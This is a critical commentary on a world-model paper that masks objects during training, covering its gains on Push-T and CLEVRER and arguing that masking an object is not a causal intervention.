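Masking objects added up to 21 points with one encoder and up to 19 with the other. The architecture was the same throughout, so the gain comes from the training objective. But the best number of objects to hide depended heavily on the encoder, and hiding four with SAVi made results worse. On Push-T, hiding one object raised planning success from 76.0% to 88.7%, close to the 91.3% of DINO-WM, which used about 100 times as many input features and took more than eight times as long to plan.

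The model only extended each video from 128 frames to 160, and a second network, trained on CLEVRER's questions, answered from the extended videos. Nobody removed an object and ran the model forward, so the higher score on counterfactual questions doesn't show that the model can simulate a counterfactual. Masking evidently gave the second network more useful information about how objects interact, but that network may have learned to answer the counterfactual questions by itself.

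Masking an object hides it from the predictor, whereas a causal intervention changes the world, so its effects spread to other objects. If someone removes a ball before it hits another, the second ball stays where it is. If the first ball is only masked, the second ball still moves when hit. The predictor can then infer cause from effect, using the second ball's later motion to infer the hidden ball's path.

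In the two-lamp example, if lamp X is masked and lamp Y is on, the best prediction is that X is on, whether a hidden coin controls both lamps, X controls Y, or Y controls X. All three wirings give the same lowest masking loss, even though switching a lamp by hand would have different effects in each. In a video, the order of events rules out some alternatives, but not a common cause.

Nam and colleagues largely accept this. They write that "causal" in their paper means predictive dependence over time, not the identification of causes, and that some variables the model relies on may be correlated only through a hidden cause. They also changed the end of the paper's title from "Latent Interventions" to "Latent Masking", although the text still describes masking as an intervention on what the predictor can observe.

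A real intervention test would remove an object from both the simulator's starting state and the model's input, run both forward, and compare what happens to the remaining objects. This should be feasible for CLEVRER because its videos come from a simulator.
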